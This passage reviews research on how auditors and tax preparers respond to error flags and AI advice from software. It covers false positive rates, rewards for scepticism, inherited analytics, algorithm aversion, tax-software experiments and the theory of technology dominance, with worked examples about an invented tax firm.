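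Several of the experiments use versions of the same case. The client's recorded sales have grown in line with earlier years, the budget and the industry, but it has fewer customers and employees. This mismatch may mean the company is inventing sales, and in 2009 Brazel, Jones and Zimbelman reported it at companies that had committed fraud. The auditor estimates what sales should be, compares the estimate with the recorded figure and decides whether to do more testing. This task is a more elaborate form of the prior-year comparison in tax software. Li, Brazel and colleagues (2023), in *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism*, adapted their version from two of the earlier experiments.

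Misstatements are rare in audits, as errors are in the invented tax firm. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, an early draft of a paper by Joseph Brazel, Justin Leiby and Tammie Schaefer, cites a study of 160 sampling tests from 51 audits. Nearly 60 per cent of the tests contained no misstatement, and in 90 per cent any misstatement was at most 0.5 per cent of the recorded balance. Of the auditors in the draft's own experiment, most of whom had several years' experience, 26 per cent had never detected a material misstatement.

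### When most flags prove harmless

In an experiment with practising auditors, Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020, *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions*) varied the false positive rate of a data analytics tool and whether the auditors were consistently rewarded for scepticism. Auditors were less sceptical about the tool's red flags when the false positive rate was higher. Consistent rewards made them more sceptical, but not when the rate was higher. The abstract does not give the size of these effects.

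"False positive rate" has two meanings, which can give very different numbers for the same tool. In statistics it usually means the false alarm rate, but some people use it for the share of flags that are false. At the louder setting of the invented tax software, the false alarm rate is 5 per cent, while 86 per cent of flags are false. Barr-Pulliam and colleagues describe their higher rate as one at which further investigation "is less likely to identify a misstatement", which fits the second meaning. This isn't conclusive, because a higher false alarm rate also lowers precision if errors stay equally common. Under either meaning, auditors were less sceptical when precision was lower.

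Some of that decline may be sensible. Under the checking rule, which weighs the expected loss against the cost of the check, a flag with lower precision is worth less effort. An auditor also has her own career to consider. If finding a misstatement earns her credit g, a fruitless check costs her c, and the precision of the flags is p, then checking pays for her personally when:

p × g > (1 − p) × c

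This is the same as p > c ÷ (c + g). If the benefit of finding an error is five times the burden of a fruitless check, she should check only when precision exceeds 17 per cent. She would ignore the invented software's flags at the setting that raises more of them, where precision is 14 per cent, and check them at the setting that raises fewer, where it is 38 per cent. If a supervisor halved the personal burden of fruitless checks, the threshold would fall to 9 per cent and she would check at both settings, though still not at a precision of 5 per cent.

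Self-interested auditors would respond to rewards at one false positive rate but not at a higher one, if the higher rate was high enough. The auditors may instead have decided the tool was useless and stopped caring what their supervisor would reward. The abstract doesn't give the rates, which would help to decide between these explanations. Both explanations imply that a firm can't make up for a very noisy tool by praising the people who use it.

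The finding is provisional. Barr-Pulliam and colleagues released it as a working paper in 2020. The curriculum vitae of one co-author, McCallen (2024), lists the paper as under second-round review at *Contemporary Accounting Research*. A later curriculum vitae from another co-author, Brazel, which includes papers from 2025, lists it as being prepared for a third submission to the same journal.

Both researchers also list an unpublished study, "False Positives vs. Hit Rates", on whether it matters how a firm describes a tool's accuracy. "Hit rate" seems to mean precision here. If so, the study tests whether auditors treat a tool described as wrong 86 per cent of the time differently from one described as right 14 per cent of the time. Under the checking rule they should treat them the same.

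### A reward that backfired

*Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* reviews earlier experiments in which supervisors discouraged juniors from reasonable checks that took time and found nothing, even when the supervisors agreed that the checks were appropriate. Supervisors withheld rewards even when the junior had obtained approval beforehand or had recorded the reason for the extra hours in the budget file. The draft calls such checks "costly skepticism". The equivalent in tax review is following up an error flag that turns out to be a false positive. Brazel's publications include a 2019 replication with "a Failed Attempt at Mitigation" in its title.

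The obvious remedy is to reward the checks. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer tried this in three experiments, described in *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors*, a press release from Brazel's university, NC State. The main experiment involved 112 practising auditors with three to five years' experience. All of them read that they had recently made a reasonable check for a supervisor they had not worked with before, and that it had found nothing. Half read that they had received a positive evaluation for it, and the other half a middling one. They then worked on the sales case, where the fall in customers and other measures was minor, moderate or severe. The main measure was whether they concluded that the sales account needed more investigation.

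| Participants | Reward | Following up red flags |
|---|---|---|
| 112 auditors | One good evaluation after a fruitless check | Less likely |
| 36 auditors | The same | Less likely |
| 52 graduate students in accounting | The same | More likely |
| 71 undergraduate and graduate students | A supervisor who consistently supports such checks | More likely |

The auditors' answers to a questionnaire suggested why the reward backfired. They were surprised to receive it, did not expect another, and preferred to avoid risk once they had it. Brazel and his co-authors link this to a well-known finding in psychology that people who feel they have gained something become more cautious about losing it. Students had not yet learned to expect criticism for fruitless checks, so the reward encouraged them.

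The rewarded auditors recognised that the severe red flags contradicted the client's claims, yet they were no more likely to act on them than on milder ones, and they were less willing to tell their manager about the severe ones. This is worse than a general drop in checking, because an auditor who checks less but concentrates on the serious cases may still be using her time well.

The contrast with students suggests, but does not prove, that auditors learn their reluctance at work. Students differ from auditors in more than their experience of supervisors, and the second experiment had only 36 auditors across its conditions. The third experiment showed a benefit from consistent support, but all its participants were students. Barr-Pulliam and colleagues studied practising auditors, so their result is more useful evidence that consistent rewards can work. It is also evidence that a high false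 positive rate cancels the rewards' effect.

The early draft also reports two correlations involving rewards for fruitless checks. Auditors who said they had been rewarded for such checks in the past were more motivated to be sceptical, although this history did not remove the harm done by the single reward in the experiment. In a survey of 127 audit supervisors, those who expected their own superiors to reward them for a subordinate's reasonable but fruitless check gave that subordinate a better evaluation. These correlations can't show that a change at the top of a firm would change behaviour further down.

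### Charts inherited from a colleague

Auditors may also respond less to a warning because someone else built the tool. Li and colleagues tested this with 173 audit seniors from four Dutch firms, with an average of 4.5 years' experience. The seniors completed the sales case online. The researchers told all of them that the work was about to go over budget and that the client's filing deadline was near.

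Most participants received five charts that set sales against other data, and one chart showed the fall in customers, employees and similar measures. These charts were identical for everyone who saw them. Only the account of where they came from differed:

- One group "developed" the charts. They wrote down which data they would use, read that they had spent many hours preparing it, and drew one chart themselves, which contained no red flag.
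- Another group read that a colleague called Sam had made the charts.
- A larger group read the same about Sam and also received a memo listing the hours Sam had spent finding and checking the data and drawing the charts.
- The last group had the figures but no charts.

The researchers recorded whether each auditor wanted more testing and whether she planned to follow up on the red flag by testing it, asking the client's management about it or telling her own manager.

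| How the auditors got the charts | Wanted more testing | Raised the red flag |
|---|---|---|
| Developed them | 54% | 37% |
| Inherited them | 26% | 21% |
| Inherited them with a memo | 34% | 47% |
| Had no charts | No significant difference from inherited | 53% |

Auditors who had developed the charts were twice as likely to want more testing as those who had inherited them. The gap of 28 percentage points is large, but each group had about 35 people, so it amounts to roughly ten auditors. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 6 to 50 points. The evidence for a difference in raising the red flag is weaker (37 against 21 per cent, with a p-value of 0.07). A p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the treatment made no difference. Li and colleagues used a one-tailed p-value, which counts only gaps in the direction they predicted. The usual two-tailed p-value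 would be about twice as high.

Li and colleagues proposed the memo as a low-cost remedy, and its results are mixed. It more than doubled the share of auditors who raised the red flag, from 21 to 47 per cent. The share who wanted more testing rose from 26 to 34 per cent, but that rise could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The paper has since appeared in the *Journal of Accounting Research*, and NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* quotes Brazel calling the 34 per cent "substantially better". The working paper's test does not support that description, only the narrower claim that auditors with the memo were more likely to mention the problem to someone.

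Auditors without charts raised the red flag far more often than those who inherited charts, 53 against 21 per cent, although both groups had the same figures. This is the most worrying result for anyone buying software, because an inherited tool was worse than none for these auditors, as the false-alarm-prone alert was for the students watching the gauge. Auditors without charts also spent 42 per cent longer on the figures than those who had developed charts, and opened the underlying data 4.4 times on average instead of 2.5. The auditors who developed charts saved that time with no clear loss of scepticism.

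Li and colleagues attribute the result to psychological ownership, the feeling that a thing is one's own. Auditors who developed the charts rated their ownership at 4.7 out of 10, against 3.6 for those who inherited them. A statistical analysis was consistent with this feeling explaining part of the difference in extra testing. The two groups did not differ significantly in how reliable they thought the charts were, or in how many said, when asked afterwards, that they had noticed the mismatch. This suggests that inheriting the charts affected what auditors did about the problem more than whether they saw it, although the groups may have been too small to show a moderate difference in noticing.

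Another explanation is that planning the charts made auditors think about which data mattered. Eleven of the developers had named non-financial measures, such as the number of employees, before they saw any chart. The auditors who inherited charts also had a writing task, but it covered the general steps of the procedure, not the data. If the benefit came from thinking about the data rather than from feeling ownership of the tool, a firm could get it by asking reviewers what they expect to see before they open the flags.

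In the main analysis, ownership did not explain the memo's effect. The effect appeared only among auditors who scored above average on a test of empathy, where 55 per cent of those with the memo raised the red flag, compared with 11 per cent of those without it. Among the others, the figures were 38 and 33 per cent. Li and colleagues made this comparison after their main tests, and each half included fewer than 20 auditors without the memo, so the result is a lead for further research. They also found that inheriting charts did harm only among auditors with more experience of using charts, which gives little reason to expect the harm to fade with familiarity.

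Tax reviewers nearly always get their tests from the software company, and auditors increasingly get theirs from others too. Participants in the Dutch experiment said that 38 per cent of the analytics they used came from someone else. Practitioners told the researchers that a central team often tests all of a client's transactions and passes the anomalies to the audit team to investigate.

### Sophisticated tools and a partner's wishes

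In the experiments so far, auditors did too little with what a tool showed them. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* reports one in which a tool's good reputation made them too lenient. The 84 participants, external auditors recruited through one researcher's professional network, had to judge whether a client had overvalued a business unit. When a company buys another for more than its identifiable assets are worth, it records the excess as goodwill, which it must write down if the business loses enough value. The client's managers had concluded that no write-down was necessary. The researchers had planted errors and inconsistencies in the case that made the business look more valuable than it was.

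The researchers told each participant that the partner in charge thought earlier audits had been either too sceptical or not sceptical enough, and that the analytics tool was either more or less sophisticated than others on the market. When the partner wanted less scepticism, auditors who believed the tool was sophisticated gave too much weight to evidence for the client's figure, but those who were told the same tool was less sophisticated did not. When the partner wanted more scepticism, the description of the tool made no difference.

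The researchers attribute this to a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality spreads to others. They add in their conclusion that auditors with an advanced tool expect the partner to judge them more kindly for reaching the conclusion the client prefers. In either case, the tool's reputation seems to have made a convenient answer easier to defend. Accounting Today gives no effect sizes, and a sample drawn from one person's contacts may not be typical. The experiment also varied auditors' beliefs about a tool in general, not their responses to particular flags.

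For tax firms, this implies that reviewers may be more willing to sign what the client or partner already wants to file if a vendor describes its anomaly detector as advanced AI. This could happen even if the description is accurate and the flags are the same.

### Evidence from an AI system

Commerford, Dennis, Joe and Ulla (2022) found that auditors gave too little weight to an AI system. In their experiment, auditors received the same evidence contradicting a client's estimate from either their firm's AI system or a human specialist. Those who received it from the AI system proposed smaller corrections to the client's figure. The difference was largest when the client had based its estimate on fairly objective inputs. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount advice because a computer produced it.

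Both groups of auditors had the same evidence, from either an AI system or a specialist, so its quality can't explain why they discounted the AI. Doing so could still be reasonable if they had grounds to think the system less reliable than a specialist, or if they felt they could question a specialist but not the system. The closest parallel in tax review is a reviewer seeing the same risk either in a language model's list before sign-off or in a colleague's review note. If tax reviewers behave like these auditors, they would make more changes in response to the colleague's note.

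Few experiments so far seem to have tested how auditors respond to flags written by a language model. Barr-Pulliam, Brown-Liburd and Munoko (2022), in *The effects of person-specific, task, and environmental factors on digital transformation*, noted that little research had examined how advanced analytics affect auditors' judgement. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) instead tests whether social pressure changes the judgements of language-model agents that do audit work themselves. The same question will arise for tax products in which agents resolve diagnostics before any person sees the return.

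### Discounting and over-reliance

Auditors ignored tools in some experiments and relied on them in another. One explanation that fits most of these results is that auditors give a tool more weight when it supports the conclusion that suits them. In the sales case, following up the red flag meant exceeding a budget and possibly annoying a client. In Commerford and colleagues' case, accepting the AI's evidence meant asking the client for a larger correction. In the goodwill case, the impressive tool helped auditors reach the lenient answer that the partner seemed to want, and had no effect when the partner wanted a stricter one.

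Commerford and colleagues' auditors faced the same client whether the evidence came from software or a specialist, so the source must have mattered, and convenience alone can't explain the result. Auditors may find it easier to set aside an inconvenient fact when a machine produced it, because no colleague will ask what became of it. Testing this would take an experiment that varies both the source of the evidence and the pressure to ignore it, with some evidence that helps the client and some that hurts.

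Distrust of the tool doesn't explain all the discounting either. In Li and colleagues' study, confidence in the charts was similar across groups, but the groups acted differently. A firm that asks its staff whether they trust the software may therefore learn little about whether they follow up its flags.

A larger weakness is that every participant saw a red flag in all versions of the sales case whose design is public. Researchers counted more testing as better. Without a comparison group looking at a client with nothing unusual, they can't tell whether a memo or a supportive supervisor made auditors better at distinguishing real problems or just readier to investigate anything. In signal detection terms, the experiments measure a change in hits but not in false alarms, so nobody can calculate sensitivity from them.

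These experiments also provide little evidence about false reassurance, because testing for it requires a case with an error that the tool missed. The goodwill experiment comes closest. It had planted errors, and auditors with a well-regarded tool gave too much weight to evidence that nothing was wrong. But the researchers did not test whether the auditors took a lack of flags as a sign that there were no errors.

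### From company accounts to tax returns

The red flag in the sales case points to fraud, while a flag on a tax return more often points to a slip, such as a misread form or a figure in the wrong box. An auditor who suspects fraud has to question the honesty of the people she works with. Peecher, a researcher quoted by the University of Illinois, says, "Over time, you learn that you ought not to cry wolf." In his experiment, experienced auditors needed a prompt to detect deception, and students did no better than chance even with one. The "false positive" that such auditors avoid is their own mistaken suspicion, not a software error. A tax reviewer who asks for a missing charity receipt accuses nobody, and the receipt usually settles the question in minutes, so she should be less inclined than an auditor to dismiss any one flag.

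A tax reviewer sees far more flags than the participants in the Dutch experiment, who each worked on one client with one red flag, outside the busy season. The invented tax firm produces nearly three flags per return, most of them in the weeks before a deadline. A modest effect on a single case could grow with repetition, or reviewers could develop routines that protect them from it. Brazel also has unpublished work on fatigue in auditors' busy season, which is more relevant to tax work than the experiments conducted outside it.

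The experiments on rewards apply only where someone else evaluates the reviewer. In a large tax practice, a partner who complains about hours spent on false positives would probably discourage checking, much as an audit supervisor does. A colleague's past requests for help can also affect how much others rely on their work. NC State's *Study: Past Help Colors Perceptions of Auditors’ Tech Work* summarises research in which audit managers thought more highly of seniors who had consulted analytics specialists, yet relied less on the analytics those seniors later did alone. A tax reviewer might similarly discount a good preparer's work because she knows the preparer often asks for help with the software.

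A sole practitioner has no supervisor to please and no manager to tell, so the measure that the memo improved most has no real counterpart in her work. On a fixed fee, though, she bears the cost of each fruitless check herself. She may have an advantage in ownership because she can choose the threshold for hiding small changes, whereas staff in a larger firm use a setting that someone else chose. The "developers" in Li and colleagues' study did little more than plan the charts and draw one of them, so choosing a few settings might be enough to make the flags feel like hers. No one has tested this on tax software.

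Auditors must also be independent of the company they audit, while a tax preparer works for the client. Company managers who want to impress investors have reasons to overstate profits, and in the sales and goodwill cases the auditor's job was to challenge a figure that was too high. A flag on a tax return may point to income that the client left out, which costs her money to correct, or to a relief that she failed to claim, which saves her money. If reviewers give more weight to convenient evidence, as auditors seem to, they would follow up flags that save the client tax more readily than flags that add to it.

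A reviewer who fears penalties more than an overpayment might do the opposite and drop a correct claim as soon as the software flags it. The equivalent in an audit is pressing a company to change a figure that was already right. Barr-Pulliam, Li, Commerford and their colleagues all looked for auditors who did too little, so their results can't show how often a false positive would lead a tax reviewer to delete the charity relief.

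## Experiments with tax software and its warnings

Researchers have studied how tax software affects its users since at least 2002. Some experiments compared people who prepared a return with software to people who prepared one by hand. Others changed one feature of the software, such as a warning, and recorded what users reported on their returns. These experiments give better evidence of deference than the audit experiments do, although nearly all the participants were taxpayers or students.

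### Audit warnings and cautious novices

*The Impact of Embedded Intelligent Agents on Tax-Reporting Decisions* (Masselli, Ricketts and colleagues, 2002) describes consumer tax software that found possible errors on forms, interpreted tax law and highlighted entries that might lead the IRS to audit the return. The researchers suspected that the audit warnings had a side effect, and in their experiment, less knowledgeable users took more conservative positions (ones that lead to more tax) when the warnings appeared.

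Brink (2016), in *The Social Science of Tax Preparation Software*, writes that these warnings influenced novices very strongly but gives no figures. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2022) write in *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* that more experienced users took the prompts into account without overreacting. Sutton and Arnold also worked on the 2002 experiment, so their reading of it is not independent.

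An audit warning is a form of anomaly detection. Brink explains that it appears when an entry looks inconsistent with what the average taxpayer in a similar situation reports. So at best it indicates how likely the tax authority is to look at the return, not how likely the entry is to be wrong. A user who drops a correct claim because of the warning has deferred to the software.

If some novices would otherwise have claimed too much, the warnings may have moved them closer to the correct tax, so more cautious reporting is not always a sign of deference. But Brink warns that if a software company sets the threshold for its warnings too low, inexperienced taxpayers could pay more than they owe.

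### A lawful deduction lost to a false positive

Suppose a self-employed consultant in the United States spends $9,000 in a year on lunches with clients. Swider explains in *CPAs vs. AI Tax Advisors* that federal rules allow a deduction of half the cost of a meal if it is an ordinary and necessary business expense, it is not lavish, the taxpayer or an employee is present, and the food is for the taxpayer or a business associate. The consultant's lunches meet every condition, and she has the receipts and a diary showing whom she met and why, so she can deduct $4,500.

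A consultant's business takes in $120,000, and she spends 7.5 per cent of it on meals. If the benchmark for similar consultants is 1.5 per cent, the tax software warns that her meals are unusually high and may attract an audit. The flag is a false positive, but her preparer deletes the deduction to avoid an audit.

If she is single, has a profit of about $95,000 and has no other income, the deletion costs her about $1,372 in federal tax. Of this, $636 is self-employment tax, which funds Social Security and Medicare, and $736 is income tax. (The income tax would be higher without two other deductions that grow with her profit.)

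Sparing her an audit would probably not justify the $1,372 that the preparer made her pay. Suppose an audit of the meals would cost her $1,500 in fees and lost time, and that the deduction would survive it. Keeping the claim is then cheaper unless it raises her chance of an audit by more than 91 percentage points. The average chance is below 1 per cent, according to the IRS statistic that Swider gave participants. Even if the meals raised her chance by five points, the expected cost would be $75.

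The mistake also tends to last, because next year's comparison will flag the lunches as new only if she claims them again. She can generally amend a return to claim a refund within three years, but only if someone notices the mistake.

At the setting that raises more flags, 14 per cent of the hypothetical tax software's flags identify real errors. If preparers deleted 100 flagged deductions of this size, they would correct 14 errors worth about $19,000 in tax, but their clients would lose 86 lawful deductions worth about $118,000. Checking the diary instead would take a preparer ten minutes per deduction.

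### Fewer errors, less often noticed

Tax software generally makes returns more accurate, whatever the effect of its individual warnings. Noga and Arnold (2002), in *Do tax decision support systems affect the accuracy of tax compliance decisions?*, compared returns prepared with software and by hand, measuring accuracy by the number of errors and the money involved. The group working by hand also had to choose the right forms from a larger set. Noga and Arnold speculated that software might give people a false sense of confidence. According to Hageman (2010), in *The Role of Confidence in Tax Return Preparation*, software made both inexperienced and experienced preparers more accurate, but the inexperienced preparers still did not match the experienced ones.

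Hageman tested that idea with 114 students, 75 from a first undergraduate tax course and 39 from a graduate one. She randomly assigned them to prepare a return on paper or with TurboTax, a widely used consumer program. The return, adapted from Noga and Arnold's, was for a married couple with two children, wages, a small business and several deductions. The students rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before preparing the return and estimated how many errors they had made afterwards.

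| | Paper (58 students) | TurboTax (56 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Made at least one error | 79% | 41% |
| Average number of errors, all students | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Average size of error, all students | $4,693 | $1,023 |
| Average number of errors among those who made any | about 6 | about 9 |

The gap of 38 percentage points in the first row is large, with a rough 95 per cent confidence interval of 22 to 55 points. Students were much less likely to make errors with the software, but the last row, calculated from Hageman's averages, shows that those who did made more of them.

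Hageman traces many of these errors to the program's interview, in which the software fills in the forms from the user's answers. One wrong answer can remove several items at once. Among the students who made errors, 26 per cent of the software users got the wages wrong, compared with 7 per cent of those on paper. For the property tax deduction, the figures were 52 and 11 per cent. Business expenses were wrong on 74 per cent of the software users' returns and 43 per cent of the paper ones, largely because students entered the couple's mortgage interest as a business cost. Hageman suggests that the program's prompts encouraged this. The students on paper did worse on the child tax credit, which 76 per cent of them omitted or miscalculated, compared with 22 per cent of the software users.

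Errors in the TurboTax returns were clustered. Most returns had none and the rest averaged nine, whereas the example of the invented tax firm assumed that errors were spread evenly, at 1 per cent of items. A reviewer who finds one wrong answer in a software-prepared return therefore has good reason to read the rest of it, whether or not the other items are flagged.

The finding on overconfidence is less secure. The paper group underestimated its errors by 1.2 on average and the software group by 1.9, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32). Hageman then dropped the students who had made no errors. Among the 69 who remained, the software group was clearly more overconfident than the paper group (p < 0.001).

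That second comparison no longer benefits from random assignment. The software probably prevented errors by students who would only have miscalculated, leaving errors by those who had misunderstood the couple's circumstances or the law. People who misunderstand something tend not to know it, with or without software. The software users who erred also had more errors to overlook. The result shows that people often fail to notice their own errors in software-prepared returns, but not that the software caused the overconfidence.

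Hageman also did not separate the program's flags from its interview and its calculations, so her results can't show whether students took the absence of a warning to mean that the return had no errors. They do show how confident students were in the software beforehand. Inexperienced students rated their ability to prepare an accurate return at 53 without software and 77 with it, while graduate students, who had more training, gave ratings of 70 and 81. With software, the novices expected to do almost as well as the graduate students, but they averaged 4.9 errors, against 1.5 for the graduate students.

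### Refund bars, prefilled figures and audit protection

Tax software also shows users a running total of their refund or the tax they still owe. Brink describes an experiment that he and Lorraine Lee published in 2015, in which people completed an invented return and decided how much cash income to report when the true amount was uncertain. Those who owed tax reported over 25 per cent less than those expecting a refund. When the researchers removed the running total from the screen, most of the difference disappeared.

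Brink and Lee explain their result with prospect theory, which holds that people take more risks to escape a loss than to increase a gain. A bar showing tax due makes the return feel like a loss, so it encourages risk-taking, while the audit warning discourages it. A preparer who removes a deduction to resolve a flag immediately sees the tax due rise. The colour and size of that figure have no bearing on whether the deduction is lawful.

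*The Effects of Prefilled Tax Returns on Taxpayer Compliance* (Doxey, Lawson and Stinson, 2021) describes two online experiments prompted by a US Senate proposal to prefill people's returns. Under some conditions, people complied less when their returns were prefilled than when they completed them themselves. Doxey and colleagues relate this to omission theory, the idea that leaving an error in place feels less blameworthy than making one. When software agents draft a return, the reviewer is checking figures she did not enter, and she may find it easier to leave a doubtful figure in place than to enter it herself.

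Some tax software companies sell audit protection services, which help customers prepare for an audit and represent them in it. In *The Impact of Audit Protection Services on Taxpayer Decision Making*, Walton (2024) varied the extent of the protection and the amount of tax owed. Taxpayers were more likely to rely on the software's prompts when they had full protection and owed more. Full protection also made them less likely to change how they reported.

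Walton draws on risk homeostasis theory, which holds that people aim for a steady level of risk, so those who feel safer in one respect take more risk in another. On this view, protection reduces the consequences of being wrong, so people have less reason to check the software's prompts. The abstract gives no effect sizes and does not specify whether the prompts pushed people towards paying more tax or less. Following the prompts would be a gamble if they pushed people towards paying less, but could be deference to the software if they pushed people towards paying more.

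### Advice from a chatbot

Older audit warnings flagged entries that looked unusual. Language models, like the newer review tools, can give an opinion on whether an entry is lawful. Swider tested how taxpayers respond to such opinions on an unclear part of the business meals rule.

The participants, recruited online, were 302 American taxpayers who had run a business or intended to. They read about Alex, a self-employed web developer who buys lunch at a café while meeting clients by video and wants to know whether the cost is deductible. The rule does not strictly require the client to be physically present, but without a client there it is harder to show that the meal had a business purpose. Some participants read advice from a certified public accountant (CPA), and others read the same advice from an AI chatbot. The advice described the question as a grey area and then concluded either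 that the meals were deductible or that they were not. Another group read no advice. Swider told all participants that the average chance of an audit was under 1 per cent.

Participants said whether Alex would take the deduction and how sure they were. Swider combined the two answers into a score from −10 (certain that Alex would not) to 10 (certain that Alex would). Without advice, the average was 3.97, a clear lean towards claiming. Advice against the deduction, from either the accountant or the chatbot, moved the average below zero. Advice in favour raised it above 3.97.

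A chatbot's opinion can therefore lead people to give up a deduction they would otherwise have claimed. Swider's result does not quite measure deference, because the law on Alex's lunches was unclear and giving up the deduction cannot be called a mistake. But the participants could not tell whether the advice was sound, so a confident false positive on the consultant's lunches, which were plainly deductible, might have had a similar effect.

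Participants also rated how likely Alex was to rely on the advice. They expected Alex to rely more on advice to claim the deduction than on advice to forgo it, and slightly more on the accountant than on the chatbot. By a rough calculation from Swider's statistics, the direction of the advice explained about 19 per cent of the variation in these ratings and the type of adviser about 2 per cent. The accountant rated slightly higher because participants believed accountants know more tax law and try harder to keep the tax bill down. They also thought accountants were more caring, but this did not affect the reliance they expected.

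Participants answered questions about the tax of an imaginary person, Alex. Researchers often ask about someone else to get franker answers, but when participants predict that Alex will give up a deduction, their own tax is unaffected. The experiment is better evidence about clients than about reviewers. A client who has asked a chatbot about deducting her lunches may already be unwilling to claim them when she sees her accountant.

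### Who took part, and with what software

As far as their published descriptions show, none of these seven experiments varied the false positive rate. Auditors responded to red flags with less scepticism when the tool was noisier, but these experiments can't show whether users of tax software would likewise have deferred less to a tool they knew was usually wrong.

| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers varied |
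|---|---|---|
| Masselli and colleagues | Taxpayers with more or less knowledge | Audit warnings |
| Noga and Arnold | Preparers with more or less experience | Software or by hand |
| Hageman | 114 students | Software or paper |
| Brink and Lee | Taxpayers | Refund or tax due, with or without the running total |
| Doxey and colleagues | Online participants | Prefilled or self-completed return |
| Walton | Taxpayers | Audit protection and tax owed |
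| Swider | 302 taxpayers | Type of adviser and direction of advice |

Five of the seven experiments studied taxpayers or other members of the public, and one studied students. Noga and Arnold's participants are called "tax preparers" and may have included professionals, but Hageman uses the same term for her students, so it is weak evidence. None of the other six experiments is described as having recruited practising tax professionals.

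Professionals may well react differently from the taxpayers studied here. Swider reviews earlier research in which tax professionals tended to seek support for the position their client preferred. They gave more weight to court decisions in the client's favour, and their searches for decisions were biased the same way. This fits the preference for convenient evidence in the audit experiments, and would make such professionals less prone to deference. Junior staff, who resemble the novices in the 2002 experiment, may be more prone to it.

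The software has also changed. Hageman's students saved their work on floppy disks and used a later program than the one in the 2002 studies. By 2009, professionals could buy a separate program, 1040 Review, to run audit checks on a client's return. CPA Practice Advisor (2009) described it as comparing income and deductions with those on similar returns to find outliers that might prompt an audit, and listed its price as $249. Since then, vendors have added language models.

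Some of the older errors should be rarer now. For example, a student is less likely to leave out wages by answering a question wrongly when the software imports the wage statement. The audit warning has probably changed least, since it still compares a taxpayer with an average, but taxpayers may have changed more. Swider suggests that people in earlier studies reported cautiously because they overestimated their chance of an audit. If so, Masselli and colleagues' warnings may have worked partly because people had an exaggerated fear of audits, which a published audit rate would now reduce.

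### The theory of technology dominance

Arnold and Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance in 1998 to explain when professionals rely on what they called intelligent decision aids, and what happens to their judgement when they do. Sutton and colleagues extended it in 2022. By reliance they mean taking the system's steps and output into account when forming one's own decision. It is a matter of degree, and it depends on four things:

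reliance = f(expertise, task complexity, familiarity, cognitive congruence)

Expertise is the user's skill at the task. Complexity is how much the task strains her abilities, and familiarity is how comfortable she is with the tool from training or use. Cognitive congruence is how closely the tool's method matches the one she thinks an expert would use.

Among people with low to moderate experience, those with less experience rely more on a tool. Experienced people rely on one mainly when the task is hard, the tool is familiar and its method makes sense to them. An experienced tax reviewer would not need software to compare two wage figures. She might rely on it for a complicated partnership return if she had used it for years and its explanation followed the order she would have worked in.

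Support for this part of the theory is reasonably good, though few studies have tested all four factors together. Sutton and colleagues name one 2005 experiment that did, but its participants all rated their familiarity with the tool as high, so it could not test the effect of familiarity. A later study of more than 100,000 credit risk assessments supported all four factors.

The theory also predicts that a novice who relies on a system with more expertise than she has is more likely to make a poor decision. The system depends on her to interpret the facts and enter them correctly, and she can't tell whether its answer is reasonable. An expert using a system at her own level should decide better than she would alone, provided that the two work together like colleagues.

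In the 2022 version, Sutton and colleagues explain that the novice spends her effort on completing the system's steps and has less left for the decision. She makes omission errors, overlooking problems the system did not flag, and commission errors, following prompts she should have checked. These correspond closely to false reassurance and deference. Rigid systems make omission errors more likely. Sutton and colleagues cite an experiment by Seow (2011) on internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent mistakes and fraud. Users who had to answer set questions about a list of controls missed more of the weaknesses not on the list than users who could write down strengths and weaknesses freely. A tax preparer who must clear a diagnostics window before filing is also working through a set list.

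Masselli and colleagues' result fits the theory, as the theory's creators say, while Hageman's fits only partly. Her less experienced students were more overconfident than the graduate students, which agrees with the general idea that novices judge their own work badly. But the 2022 version of the theory also predicts that using an intelligent system makes novices worse at judging their own knowledge. In Hageman's full sample, software had no detectable effect on overconfidence, and there was no sign that it affected novices more than the others (p = 0.75). With only about 20 graduate students in each condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

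Novices also gained most from the software. Their average error fell from $6,259 on paper to $1,260 with TurboTax, while the graduate students' fell from $924 to $597. The theory compares novices and experts who use the same tool, so these results do not refute it. A firm deciding whether to buy software needs to compare the same staff with and without the tool.

Other results suggest that the theory leaves out what the user wants the answer to be. Its four factors describe only the user, the task and the tool. Swider's participants expected more reliance on advice that saved tax, and Walton's relied more on prompts when they were protected and owed more. Auditors also seem to give a tool more weight when it supports a convenient conclusion. A version of the theory for tax review would need to account for who gains from accepting the flag.

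The theory is also too hopeful about experts, at least with systems as people usually build them. Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that recent results for experts are weaker than the theory predicted, and blame systems that do not let the expert contribute. They cite a study by Goddard and colleagues (2014) in which doctors using diagnostic software abandoned their own diagnosis if it was not among the options on the screen. In 5.2 per cent of all cases, the diagnosis they gave up had been right. More experienced doctors did this less often, but they still did it.

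### Skills that fall out of use

According to the theory, long-term use of an intelligent aid erodes the user's own skill, a danger also noted in professional guidance. In the 2022 version, novices who only operate the system never develop a good understanding of the work, and experts who let the system take over lose theirs through lack of practice. An expert who has gone long enough without practice becomes as vulnerable to the system's mistakes as a novice. The decline should be slower with systems that explain how they use the information and faster with AI whose reasoning nobody can explain.

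A single-session experiment cannot test whether relying on error flags erodes reviewers' skills over time. Sutton and colleagues summarise the nearest evidence from tax, a case study of a company that adopted a system for a corporate tax planning task and discontinued it a few years later. By then, the people who used to do the task could no longer do it on their own. The study covers only one company, and its staff had stopped doing the work altogether. A reviewer who starts from the flags but still reads returns keeps some practice.

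Tax reviewers are probably most at risk of losing the ability to notice unflagged errors, because the software gives them the fewest chances to use it. In the invented tax firm, the reviewer caught 300 of 500 errors unaided. Suppose that with the software she corrects 70 per cent of the 400 flagged errors and finds 30 per cent of the other 100. She then catches 310, ten more than she did alone. If after some years she finds only 15 per cent of the unflagged errors, she catches 295, five fewer than she did alone.

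Her firm could easily misread this. If the number of errors she catches without the software has fallen to 200, a new trial would show the software adding 95 catches, even though she now catches five fewer errors with it than she did before the firm bought it.

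## Surveys and records from accounting firms

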